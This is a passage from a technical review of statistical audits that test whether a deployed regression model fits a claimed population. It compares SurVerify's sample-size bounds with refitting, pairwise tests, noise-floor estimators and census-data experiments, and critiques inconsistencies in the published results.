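$$\hat{\mathcal R}_S(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i f(x_i)\right],$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are again coin tosses. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the intuition: if a class can't fit random noise well, a model's performance on the sample is a reliable guide to its performance on the population.

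The proof uses a second sample from the same distribution. Swapping the $i$-th record of one sample with the $i$-th of the other doesn't change the probabilities, so a coin toss can decide each swap, which brings in the random signs. The largest gap between sample loss and expected loss, over all models in the class, therefore averages at most twice the complexity of the losses. Replacing one record changes that largest gap by at most $4/m$, so it is rarely far from its average. With outcomes and predictions between $-1$ and 1, the squared error changes at most four times as fast as the prediction, so the complexity of the losses is at most four times that of the models.

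Combining these steps, Basu and colleagues find that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\nu_S-\hat L_S(f_S)\big|\le 8\,\hat{\mathcal R}_S(\mathcal F)+12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

They then require each term on the right to be at most $\varepsilon/20$.

Ridge regression has complexity at most $\sqrt{d/m}$ if the norm of its weights $\theta$ is at most 1 and each record has $d$ inputs between $-1$ and 1. To see this, let $v=\sum_i\sigma_i x_i$. The match between the model and the coin tosses is $\theta^\top v/m$, which is at most $\|v\|/m$ and reaches it when $\theta$ has norm 1 and points in the direction of $v$. Because the tosses are independent, the average of $\|v\|^2$ is the sum of the records' squared lengths, which is at most $md$. Dividing the square root of $md$ by $m$ gives the bound.

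In lasso, the best match puts all the weight on the input that happens to follow the tosses most closely. The largest of $d$ accidental matches grows only with the logarithm of $d$, and the complexity is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/m}$. Basu and colleagues take both bounds from *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020).

They also state that $\ln(s)$ can replace $\ln(d)$ for lasso models that use at most $s$ inputs. This argument doesn't support that claim, because the best match already uses a single input. Limiting the number of inputs therefore leaves the complexity unchanged, and the developer still chose that input from all $d$.

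### How loose they are

The published sample requirement is larger than necessary, partly because of arithmetic. For ridge, keeping the first term at $\varepsilon/20$ requires $25{,}600\,d/\varepsilon^2$ records, half the published figure. The reduced requirement is still 102 million records for ten variables.

The bound is loose mostly because it must hold for every model in the class, including the one whose sample loss is furthest from its expected loss. It also allows for losses that vary as much as their range permits. For the model with the smallest training loss, the gap between sample and expected loss is usually much smaller, and the losses vary much less.

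Ordinary least squares gives an idea of how many records the developer actually needs. Suppose the true relationship is linear in ten inputs, and the noise is normal with a variance of 0.25. Overfitting lowers the training loss by $10\times0.25/m$ on average, and random variation in the loss has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.125/m}$. By a normal approximation, about 24,000 records keep the training loss within $0.1\varepsilon=0.005$ of the floor with probability 29/30. At that size, overfitting accounts for only 0.0001 of the 0.005. With a thousand inputs, the developer needs about 97,000 records. The sample therefore has to grow with $d$, but far more slowly than the ridge formula suggests.

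The synthetic experiments of Basu and colleagues also suggest that SurVerify can work with far fewer training records than their formula requires. With 50 inputs and a tolerance of 0.05, the formula requires about a billion. They used 100,000, and SurVerify still accepted and rejected correctly. An auditor who enforced the published minimum would turn away nearly every developer, but without it the auditor has no proof that the training loss accurately estimates the floor in the developer's own population, though it probably does for ridge regression with few inputs and tens of thousands of records.

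### Refitting the model on the audit sample

The obvious alternative to SurVerify is to fit a new model to the audit sample and measure how far the deployed model is from it. Basu and colleagues prove that this requires at least on the order of $d\lambda\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ records, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\lambda$ is a lower limit on how much the inputs vary in any direction. Refitting therefore appears to need more records than SurVerify's $1/\varepsilon^2$, by a factor proportional to $d$.

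In the bound for refitting, $\varepsilon$ is an error in the functional distance itself, but in SurVerify it is a squared distance. Replacing $\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon$ in the refitting bound puts it in SurVerify's units. Refitting then needs on the order of $d\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ samples, leaving out $\lambda$, while SurVerify needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The number of samples for refitting grows faster with the number of variables than SurVerify's does, but more slowly as the tolerance shrinks.

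The cost of refitting is well understood. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, studied the excess loss of a linear model fitted to $n$ records. For normally distributed inputs, least squares has an average excess loss of

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}$$

when the true relationship is linear and the noise variance is constant. No method can guarantee an average below $\sigma^2d/(n-d+1)$ for all linear relationships, whatever the distribution of the inputs. If the relationship is curved, the excess loss is still about $\sigma^2d/n$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$, under some regularity conditions, with $\sigma^2$ now bounding the mean squared residual at every $x$.

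Basu and colleagues don't compare the two approaches numerically, but these results allow such a comparison. Take $d=10$, $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$. Suppose the inputs and the noise are normal, the true relationship is linear, no limit on the weights binds, and the auditor has enough unlabelled records to compute the distance between any two known models exactly.

The auditor should accept at distances up to $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$ and reject beyond $\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.224$. With a threshold halfway between them, both verdicts are correct if the refitted model is within 0.062 of $f^*$, a squared distance of 0.0038. With about 1,060 records, the refitted model is that close with probability 90%. SurVerify's published formula requires 18,843 records.

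| Variables | Refitting | SurVerify, published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 18,843 |
| 100 | 7,900 | 18,843 |
| 250 | 18,500 | 18,843 |
| 1,000 | 70,000 | 18,843 |

SurVerify needs fewer records above about 250 variables, or above about 1,075 with the corrected Hoeffding constant. This threshold is roughly proportional to $1/(\sigma^2\varepsilon)$, so it falls as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ gets looser. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, it is about 42 variables.

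An auditor can use the same refit with fewer records by correcting for its errors. These errors inflate the measured squared distance by a predictable amount, and subtracting that amount gives an unbiased estimate. Carpentier, Collier and colleagues (2018) analyse an estimator of this kind in *Minimax rate of testing in sparse linear regression*. In the example, the correction reduces the requirement from 1,060 records to about 160.

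The comparison with SurVerify isn't entirely fair, because the refit assumes normal noise and Hoeffding's inequality, which SurVerify uses, does not. If SurVerify's auditor could also assume normal noise and knew the noise floor exactly, about 640 records would be enough. That is still four times as many as the better refit needs with ten variables, but the refit's advantage disappears at roughly 200 variables.

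Basu and colleagues also argue that SurVerify's dependence on $\varepsilon$ can't be improved, because telling apart two loss distributions whose means differ by $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ records. This is true of an auditor who looks only at the losses, but refitting also uses the inputs, which show whether the errors follow a pattern.

Refitting also suits an audit because it doesn't use the training loss. A developer can't influence the result by misreporting that loss, and a difference in noise floors doesn't distort the result. Refitting would reveal the squared distance of 0.30 for the model trained on sales staff, which SurVerify accepts because of its high training loss.

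The auditor faces three practical obstacles. First, the relevant $d$ is the number of weights, not the number of survey questions, and one question can add hundreds of weights if the model gives each occupation its own. Second, a kernel model may have more transformed inputs than the auditor has records, in which case least squares has no unique solution. Third, the auditor has to fit the same model class as the developer, including any limit on the weights.

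Yes/no inputs such as sex create a further difficulty in theory. Mourtada shows that no method has a finite guarantee on its average excess loss if all the sampled workers could, by chance, have the same value for an input that varies in the population. This almost never happens with a few hundred workers drawn from a population split evenly by sex, so it matters for the average but not for a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$. A rare occupation is a more realistic problem, since a small sample may well include nobody who has it.

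### The weakest mismatch that any test can find

Both approaches are special cases of an older problem, testing whether a regression contains any signal. Let $Z=y-f_S(x)$ be a worker's income minus the deployed model's prediction. If $f_S$ equals $f^*$, $Z$ is only noise. Otherwise, $Z$ also contains a linear signal with weights $\theta$, the difference between the two models' weights.

Ingster, Tsybakov and Verzelen (2010), in *Detection boundary in sparse regression*, worked out how strong a signal must be for some test to find it. They write $p$ for the number of inputs, and assume that the noise is normal with a known variance and that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. In that case, $\|\theta\|^2$ is exactly the squared functional distance. In units of the noise variance, the smallest detectable squared signal is of order

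$$\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt p}{n},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right\}$$

when the signal may be spread over many inputs. Well below this level, every test is hardly better than guessing. Two simple tests together reach it. Up to scaling, they use

$$T_0=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Z_i^2-\sigma^2,\qquad T_1=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<k}Z_iZ_k\,x_i^\top x_k .$$

$T_0$ sums the squares and compares them with the known noise variance $\sigma^2$. SurVerify does the same, with the training loss in place of $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ squares varies by about $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$ regardless of the number of inputs $p$, which explains the $1/\sqrt n$ and the absence of $p$.

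$T_1$ compares workers in pairs. If the deployed model gives education too little weight, two graduates will both tend to earn more than it predicts. Their remainders have the same sign and their inputs are similar, so the pair adds a positive amount to the sum. The noise in one worker's income is independent of the noise in another's, so it averages out, and each pair has an expected value of $\|\theta\|^2$. The noise in a single pair is typically about $\sigma^2\sqrt p$, but averaging over about $n^2/2$ pairs reduces it to the order of $\sigma^2\sqrt p/n$.

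To detect a squared distance of $\varepsilon$, the pairwise test therefore needs on the order of $\sigma^2\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ records, and the sum of squares needs on the order of $\sigma^4/\varepsilon^2$. The two are equal at $d=(\sigma^2/\varepsilon)^2$, which is 625 in the example with $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. Ignoring constants, SurVerify's approach is the best possible only above that number of variables.

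Fewer samples are enough if the mismatch involves only a few inputs. When at most $k$ weights differ and $k$ is well below $\sqrt p$, Ingster and colleagues find a boundary of order $k\ln(p)/n$ instead of $\sqrt p/n$. With 10,000 inputs and three wrong weights, $k\ln(p)$ is about 28, while $\sqrt p$ is 100.

These results concern a signal of exactly zero, whereas an auditor has to accept small distances. For total variation, tolerance of this kind makes testing much more expensive, but here it seems to cost little. Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, studied the simpler problem of deciding whether the mean of a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions is close to zero or far from it. In ordinary Euclidean distance, a tolerance up to the size of the smallest detectable signal doesn't change the order of the gap that a test needs. Larger tolerances even allow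 a smaller gap. *Learning multivariate Gaussians with imperfect advice* (2024) gives a sample size of order

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon_2^2-\varepsilon_1^2}\,\ln\frac1\delta$$

for accepting distances up to $\varepsilon_1$ and rejecting those above $\varepsilon_2$, provided $d$ is large enough. With SurVerify's squared limits of $\varepsilon$ and $5\varepsilon$, the denominator is $4\varepsilon$ and the condition is $d\ge400$. For regression itself, the result of Carpentier and colleagues points the same way. Their estimator measures the size of the signal as accurately as any test can detect it, up to constant factors, when the inputs are normal and there are more records than inputs.

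### What knowing the noise floor is worth

SurVerify's independence from $d$ relies on the $1/\sqrt n$ part of the boundary, which only $T_0$ reaches. Without a value for $\sigma^2$, we can't tell whether a large sum of squares comes from a large mismatch or from noisy incomes.

Carpentier, Collier and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the ℓ2-norm and testing in sparse linear regression*, found how strong a signal must be to be detectable when the noise variance is unknown. If the number of inputs $p$ is at most a small fraction of the number of records $n$, the smallest detectable squared signal is still of order $\sqrt p/n$, as it is when the variance is known. But the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, which is achievable with more inputs when the variance is known, no longer applies. Once $p$ reaches about $n^2$, no test can reliably detect a signal spread over many inputs, even if it is as strong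 as the noise.

Kong and Valiant quote a version of this limit for the case where the inputs explain either none of an outcome's variance or 99% of it. With fewer than some constant multiple of $\sqrt d$ records, no method can tell which is true with probability above two thirds.

Suppose a model has a million inputs, and the auditor wants to detect a squared distance of one tenth of the noise variance. Ignoring constants, the auditor needs about $1/0.1^2=100$ records if they know the noise floor and about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}/0.1=10{,}000$ if they don't.

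In SurVerify, this knowledge comes from the training loss. It helps a lot when a model has very many inputs, provided the two populations have the same noise floor. In principle, it doesn't help with the ten-variable income model, because the auditor can detect the same distance without it.

### Estimating the floor without learning the model

An auditor who doubts the training loss but has too few records to refit the model can use Kong and Valiant's estimator of the noise floor, which subtracts explained variance from total variance. If the inputs have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation with each other, and the outcome has mean zero, the estimate is

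$$\hat\nu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i^2-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<k}y_iy_k\,x_i^\top x_k .$$

The second part is the same average over pairs as in $T_1$, with incomes in place of remainders.

An auditor can measure how well the best model fits without knowing what that model is. Kong and Valiant illustrate why. They divide the records into those with positive and those with negative outcomes, and average the inputs in each group. The two averages are the same in expectation if the outcomes are pure noise, and differ if the inputs matter. With few records, each of the $d$ coordinates of these averages is too noisy to reveal the weights. But the squared distance between the averages can still be estimated, because it is a single number that sums over all $d$ coordinates, and their errors largely cancel.

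For outcomes with variance 1, the estimate's error is at most of order $\sqrt{d+n}/n$ with any fixed probability, provided the data don't have very heavy tails. About $\sqrt d$ records are enough for a rough answer, compared with about $d$ for learning the model. The method estimates the expected loss of the best linear model, even if the relationship isn't linear or the noise depends on the inputs. This loss equals the noise floor $\nu^*$ when no limit on the weights binds.

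The auditor needs on the order of $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ or $1/\varepsilon^2$ records, whichever is larger, to find the floor to within $\varepsilon$. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ term comes from estimating the total variance of the outcome. An auditor who wants the distance rather than the floor can avoid this term by applying the pairwise sum to the remainders $Z$, because the total variance is then no longer needed.

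An audit also needs a margin of error for such estimates. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference for Multivariate High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2025) provides standard errors that become accurate as the sample grows, and covers several correlated outcomes at once. Its estimate comes from two equations for average quantities and doesn't require the individual weights.

All of this assumes that the auditor knows how the inputs vary together. Real inputs such as age and experience are correlated, so the auditor first has to transform them to remove the correlation. This requires only unlabelled records. Kong and Valiant note that on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them suffice for inputs with thin tails, though this adds an error of order $\varepsilon$ to the floor. A national statistics office may already publish the necessary averages.

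The problem is much harder without this information, because part of the signal may lie in a combination of inputs that barely varies, such as the difference between age and years since leaving school. A small sample gives little information about such combinations. Kong and Valiant partly overcome this by using longer chains of records instead of pairs. The chains give several quantities that underweight these combinations, and a weighted sum of the quantities approximates the explained variance.

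If no combination of inputs varies much less than the others, this takes on the order of $d^{\,1-1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ records for an error of order $\varepsilon$. If some combinations may vary very little, it takes on the order of $d^{\,1-\sqrt\varepsilon}$, as long as neither the inputs nor the weights are too large. Both counts also include factors that depend only on $\varepsilon$ and can be large. Leaving those factors out, a million inputs and $\varepsilon=0.01$ give about 50,000 and 250,000 records, compared with $\sqrt d=1{,}000$ when the covariance is known. Kong and Valiant prove that no method can improve on either exponent.

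They also prove that some assumption is necessary. If nothing limits the size of the weights or the variation of the inputs, no method can reliably distinguish outcomes that are an exact linear function of the inputs from pure noise until the number of records is proportional to $d$, which is about as many as refitting the model would take.

Kong and Valiant warn that real data often resemble the hard case, in which many combinations of inputs vary little but still carry much of the signal. They also suggest a comparison that an auditor who holds the training sample could make. The auditor would estimate the share of variance that a linear model can explain in the pooled training and audit samples, and then in each sample separately. A lower share in the pooled data would suggest that the inputs predict incomes differently in the two populations. Kong and Valiant propose this for future work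 and don't analyse its error rates.

The table shows how the number of labelled audit records needed for a linear model grows, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on $\delta$. The noise variance is $\sigma^2$, and $\varepsilon$ is a squared distance, except in the rows on the noise floor, where it is the permitted error.

| Method | What it relies on | Labelled audit records |
|---|---|---|
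| SurVerify | equal noise floors, a large training sample and an accurate training loss | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Refit and measure the distance | more records than weights | $d\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ |
| Refit and subtract its expected error | well-behaved inputs and several times more records than weights | $\sigma^2\sqrt d/\varepsilon$, but at least order $d$ |
| Compare remainders in pairs | known covariance of the inputs | $\sigma^2\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ |
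| Estimate the noise floor, known covariance | tails that are not too heavy | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ or $1/\varepsilon^2$, whichever is larger |
| Estimate the noise floor, unknown covariance | every combination of inputs varies substantially; bounded weights | $d^{\,1-1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$, times a factor depending on $\varepsilon$ |
| Estimate the noise floor, unknown covariance | bounded inputs and weights only | $d^{\,1-\sqrt\varepsilon}$, times a factor depending on $\varepsilon$ |
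| Estimate the noise floor by any method | no limit on the inputs' variation or the weights | at least order $d$ |

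## What tests on census data show

The sample sizes derived so far are large enough for the worst possible data, and a test may do much better on ordinary records. Basu and colleagues ran SurVerify on synthetic data and US census data, and it accepted and rejected models roughly where the theory predicts. But their tables conflict with their text for several settings, and all their census runs use the same mismatched pair of populations.

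### The income records

Ding and colleagues built their income dataset to replace UCI Adult, which had appeared in more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness. UCI Adult comes from a 1994 survey and records income only as above or below $50,000. About 76% of all people in the data and 89% of the women fell below that threshold. A simple model was correct for 92.7% of the women and 85% of everyone, largely because so few women earned more than $50,000. A group can therefore be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the training data, which is why noise floors differ between groups.

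The new dataset uses a public file of individual answers to the American Community Survey. Federal law requires households to take part, so response rates are high. To protect privacy, the Census Bureau releases the answers of only some respondents and limits the geographic detail. Ding and colleagues provide 255 datasets, one for each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the California records, and its inputs include age, race, sex, education, occupation, marital status, place of birth and working hours.

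The survey asks for the amount of income, so a regression can predict that amount instead of the standard yes/no label. Basu and colleagues report fitting a linear regression to the "normalized" dataset, but they don't say whether the outcome was the amount or the label, or how they rescaled it.

### SurVerify on synthetic data

In the synthetic runs described earlier, the outcome is a weighted sum of 50 inputs plus normal noise. The 50 weights scatter around zero for the training distribution and around a number $\mu$ for the claimed distribution. Basu and colleagues raised $\mu$ from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, with a tolerance of 0.05. Besides the ridge results already given, the table shows lasso results and the average number of audit records used at each squared distance.

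| $\mu$ | Ridge: distance | Accepted | Records | Lasso: distance | Accepted | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 100% | 818 | 0.03 | 100% | 818 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 96% | 818 | 0.11 | 100% | 818 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 74% | 818 | 0.13 | 96% | 818 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 6% | 811 | 0.16 | 66% | 818 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0 | 758 | 0.20 | 10% | 809 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 575 | 0.24 | 0 | 726 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 122 |
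| 2.0 | 0.86 | 0 | 28 | 0.85 | 0 | 36 |
| 3.0 | 1.88 | 0 | 9 | 1.87 | 0 | 9 |

The ridge distances closely follow $0.04+0.2\mu^2$, which confirms that the column Basu and colleagues label FDD contains squared distances. For lasso, the acceptance rate crosses one half at about 0.17, slightly above the 0.15 threshold.

The guarantee covers squared distances up to 0.05 and above 0.25, and the test made no errors in either range. This is good evidence that the error rate is below 10%, but it can't establish a rate as low as 1%, because a test that errs 6% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors in 50 runs. None of the runs used a nearly perfect model, since the smallest distance was 0.03.

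The set-up as described doesn't produce these distances. With 50 independent inputs of variance 1, shifting every weight by $\mu$ gives a squared distance of about $50\mu^2$, which is 450 at $\mu=3$, but the table lists 1.88. Basu and colleagues presumably rescaled the data without saying so. They also report fitting the models with a standard routine for ordinary least squares, which puts no limit on the weights, so it is unclear how the ridge and lasso runs differed.

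### Which error budget?

The figure captions give $\delta=0.1$, but the appendix gives $\delta=0.01$ throughout. The published formula for the maximum number of audit records gives 754 at $\delta=0.1$ and 1,264 at $\delta=0.01$, but the synthetic runs used 818. Replacing $\ln(3/\delta)$ with $\ln(4/\delta)$ in the formula gives 818 at $\delta=0.1$. The stopping times also fit 0.1 better than 0.01, so the appendix is probably wrong about these runs.

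At the same tolerance of 0.05, the census runs have a different maximum audit sample: 2,195 records for ridge and 2,285 for lasso, although the formula doesn't depend on the model class. These sizes correspond to logarithms of 20,000 and 30,000. Since $3/0.0001=30{,}000$, the census runs probably used $\delta=0.0001$, with a small error in the ridge version. Their audit samples are about three times as large as the formula requires for the $\delta$ in the captions.

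### Trained on women, audited on men

The census runs vary the tolerance while the distance between the women's and men's models stays fixed, at a reported 0.0258 for ridge and 0.0259 for lasso. Basu and colleagues tried 18 tolerances, with 50 runs at each. The table shows half of these tolerances, with the maximum number of records in brackets.

| $\varepsilon$ | Ridge: accepted | Records used | Lasso: accepted | Records used |
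|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 2,195 (2,195) | 100% | 2,285 (2,285) |
| 0.02 | 100% | 13,717 (13,717) | 98% | 14,279 (14,279) |
| 0.015 | 94% | 24,386 (24,386) | 98% | 25,384 (25,384) |
| 0.0125 | 52% | 35,115 (35,115) | 76% | 36,551 (36,553) |
| 0.01 | 12% | 53,222 (54,867) | 8% | 53,262 (57,114) |
| 0.009 | 0 | 57,022 (67,737) | 0 | 60,467 (70,511) |
| 0.005 | 0 | 47,414 (219,468) | 0 | 45,721 (228,454) |
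| 0.001 | 0 | 44,301 (5.5 million) | 0 | 41,880 (5.7 million) |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 42,207 (21.9 million) | 0 | 43,961 (22.8 million) |

If 0.0258 is a squared distance, as in the synthetic tables, the guarantee requires SurVerify to accept at tolerances of 0.0258 or more and reject at tolerances below 0.0052. SurVerify accepted at least 98% of the time at the three tolerances in the first range and always rejected at the seven in the second. The guarantee allows either verdict at the eight tolerances in between.

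Early stopping makes a great difference at strict tolerances. Below 0.009, the test needs between 42,000 and 61,000 records whatever the tolerance, because the size of the loss gap largely determines how soon it can reject. At 0.0005 it stopped after 0.2% of the maximum. An honest developer's model would need the full 21.9 million records, but the national file has fewer than 1.7 million. (Basu and colleagues also print the share of the maximum that each setting used. In the ridge table most of these shares don't match the record counts beside them, and seem to come from the lasso table, one row out of place.)

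The paper doesn't report how many women's records the model was trained on. There can't have been enough for the guarantee, which requires far more records than the whole national file contains. The census results therefore show how SurVerify performs with fewer training records than its proof requires.

A squared distance of 0.0258 means the two models' predictions typically differ by 0.16, but how much income that represents depends on how Basu and colleagues scaled the data. If they divided incomes by a maximum of a million dollars, the difference would be 160,000 dollars, which is far too much for two models of ordinary workers' pay. If they measured income in standard deviations, 0.16 is plausible, but then some incomes lie outside the range from −1 to 1 that the theory assumes.

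There is some sign of such incomes in the record counts. At a tolerance of 0.04, the test accepted ridge in 49 of 50 runs and used 3,361 records on average, out of a maximum of 3,430. The average can be this high only if the one rejection came within the first few records. At 0.03, ridge and lasso each had one such early rejection. If squared errors were at most 4, the test could reject that soon only after several very large errors close together. A single man with an extreme income is a more likely cause. If so, the early exit can reject a model because of one worker, a case the proof rules out by assumption.

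### Does a correlation of 0.88 show unequal noise?

Basu and colleagues say the census data violate their assumption of constant noise variance, citing a correlation of 0.88 between the outcome $y$ and the residual $y-f(x)$. But a model that explains little of the variation in income produces a similarly high correlation even when the noise variance is constant.

Write $e$ for the residual of a least-squares model with an intercept, so that $y=f(x)+e$. Such a model's residuals are uncorrelated with its predictions on the data used to fit it. The covariance of $y$ and $e$ is therefore just the variance of $e$, and

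$$\mathrm{corr}(y,e)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(y)\,\mathrm{Var}(e)}}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}}=\sqrt{1-R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. A correlation of 0.88 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.23. People with very high incomes have large positive residuals because the model can't tell from a few facts that they earn so much.

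SurVerify can tolerate noise that varies from worker to worker, as long as the noise floor is the same in both populations. The noise may well vary, and one could detect this by checking whether squared residuals are larger for some kinds of workers than for others, for example in high-paid occupations. But it is more useful to fit one model to women and another to men and compare their losses, which Basu and colleagues don't report.

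### A loss gap larger than the distance

The tables allow a rough estimate of the gap between the loss on men and the training loss. SurVerify should accept about half the time when this gap is $3\varepsilon$. For ridge, it accepts about half the time near $\varepsilon=0.0125$, so the gap is about 0.0375. Interpolating between tolerances gives 0.037 for ridge and 0.035 for lasso.

The stopping times give a second estimate of the gap, using the earlier formula for how long the test takes to reject a bad model. For the census runs at tolerances of 0.005 and below, the estimate is about 0.03 if $\delta$ was 0.1 and about 0.036 if $\delta$ was 0.0001. The estimate of 0.036 agrees better with the one from acceptance rates, and the maximum record counts also suggest that $\delta$ was 0.0001.

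All of these estimates are above the reported squared distance of 0.026. If men's incomes were harder to predict than women's, the noise floor would be higher for men, which would produce an excess of about 0.01. In that case, SurVerify overstates the distance by about 40% and starts to reject at a looser tolerance than it should.

This reading is tentative, because overfitting that makes the training loss too low would also widen the gap, as would a limit on the weights that binds for men. Basu and colleagues also don't explain how they calculated the distance, so the printed value may be wrong. The loss of a model fitted to men would show whether the reading is right, because subtracting the women's training loss from it gives the difference in floors.

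### Finding the groups a model fails

SurVerify gives one verdict about a whole population. Cherian and Candès ask which groups within a population have unusually high errors. For each group, they calculate how far its average loss exceeds the overall average. They repeat the calculation on many samples drawn with replacement from the audit records (the bootstrap). The spread of the results indicates how large an excess could arise by chance.

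Testing many groups produces some false alarms, so the method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. With a limit of 10%, about nine flags in ten should be correct. The limit is proven to hold for large samples if the comparison value is known in advance and either the groups don't overlap or the loss can only be 0 or 1.

Cherian and Candès trained models on census data from 1,000 Californians and drew audit samples of 100 to 3,200 people from the rest. One task was to flag groups for which the squared error of predicted income was above average. This task doesn't meet the conditions of the proof, because squared error is not limited to 0 or 1 and the average is itself an estimate. Even so, over 1,000 repetitions the false discovery rate was far below 10% at every sample size, both for this task and for two others based on yes/no errors. The procedure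 is conservative because few groups have errors exactly at the limit. Cherian and Candès don't report how many of the groups with high errors it found, so its power on these data is unknown.

If a developer had trained only on data from women, this method might flag men, so the auditor would know where to look. But it has the same weakness as SurVerify, because even a model trained on a perfect sample of all workers would have above-average errors for men if men's incomes were harder to predict.

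### Audits that include controls

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *AuditLock*, deal with a related problem. A statistical office that wants to release an artificial copy of a confidential file needs to know whether a model trained on the copy performs about as well as one trained on real records. Opoku and Banahene run both models on the same audit records and average the difference in their losses. With $f_S$ for the model under test and $f_R$ for the model trained on real records, this estimates

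$$L^*(f_S)-L^*(f_R)=\big(L^*(f_S)-\nu^*\big)-\big(L^*(f_R)-\nu^*\big).$$

The noise floor $\nu^*$ cancels because both losses come from the same population. An auditor could test a developer's claim the same way, by training $f_R$ on some records from the claimed population. The calculation uses no training loss, so unequal noise floors can't distort it. But if $f_R$ differs from the reference model, the difference in losses understates how far $f_S$ is from that model.

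The auditors fix the tolerance before opening the audit sample. To choose it, they train pairs of models on separate real samples, run 200 practice audits on other development records, and record the smallest difference each audit can certify when nothing is wrong. They set the tolerance at the level that 90% of these results stay below, rounded up to a multiple of 0.005. In the first round of audits, the tolerance could not go below 0.02.

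Each audit also includes two controls. The negative control is an artificial dataset generated as if all the variables were unrelated, and the audit has to show that its loss is outside the tolerance. The positive control is a second sample of real records, which has to pass. A case counts as informative only if both controls give the required results.

Opoku and Banahene used census records from 2024. The models predict a yes/no outcome, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The table gives the tolerance, the lower bound on the gap for the negative control, and the upper bounds on the gap for the positive control and for a Gaussian copula. A Gaussian copula is a statistical model that reproduces each variable's distribution and the correlations between variables.

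| State and model | Tolerance | Negative control, at least | Positive control, at most | Copula, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, logistic regression | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Illinois, logistic regression | 0.020 | 0.078 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Ohio, logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.086 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Ohio, boosted decision trees | 0.015 | 0.086 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Georgia, logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
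| Georgia, boosted decision trees | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.013 |

All six cases were informative, and the copula passed each time. A simpler method, which draws each variable separately given the outcome, passed in three. None of the 24 artificial datasets generated by neural networks passed, though Opoku and Banahene trained the networks on only 4,000 records with default settings. The copula passed in all four Ohio and Georgia cases only because the tolerance was rounded.

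These audits reached tolerances of 0.010 with only 11,000 to 13,000 people per state. This was possible because two reasonable models make similar errors on most people, so the difference between their losses varies little, and the bounds tighten when that variance is low. With Hoeffding's inequality, even the positive control would have had an upper bound of about 0.05 and failed in every state.

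The advantage disappears if the implementation is wrong. An earlier release of the AuditLock software used a variance term only a quarter of the correct size. On one simulated dataset, its bounds failed in 18.6% of runs, when they should have failed in at most 5%.

Basu and colleagues did not include a positive control in their census runs, such as a model trained on some of the men and audited on others. Without one, we don't know how often SurVerify would reject an honest developer on real incomes.

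### Survey weights

SurVerify assumes independent draws from the claimed population, but some kinds of people are more likely than others to be in the census file. The Census Bureau therefore gives each record a weight, roughly the number of people it represents. An auditor who draws records from the file with equal probability tests a claim about the people in the file rather than the country's workers.

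Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, audited several models on Californian census records and found that weighting the records changed 4 of 96 verdicts. In one case, a language model guessed whether people were employed. The gap between its error rates for men and women was 0.0515 without weights and 0.0353 with them, so only the unweighted gap exceeded the tolerance of 0.05.

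One remedy is to weight the losses. With $w_i$ for the weight of the $i$-th record and $Z_i$ for its squared error, the auditor uses $\sum_i w_iZ_i/\sum_i w_i$ instead of the plain average. This makes the result less precise, because the records with large weights dominate. If the losses vary equally for everyone, $n$ weighted records are worth about

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

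equally weighted ones. If half the records have weight 1 and half have weight 3, then 1,000 records are worth 800.

The auditor can also draw records with replacement, with probability proportional to their weights. The draws are then independent, so Hoeffding's inequality and SurVerify apply unchanged, but they account only for the error from sampling the file. The file is itself a sample, and for a small state or a rare occupation, its own sampling error may be larger than the error from drawing records from it.

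The Census Bureau supplies 80 extra sets of weights, called replicate weights, for estimating that error. The auditor calculates the average loss $\bar Z$ with the main weights and then again with each replicate set, which gives $\bar Z_1,\dots,\bar Z_{80}$. The squared standard error is

$$\frac{4}{80}\sum_{r=1}^{80}\big(\bar Z_r-\bar Z\big)^2 .$$

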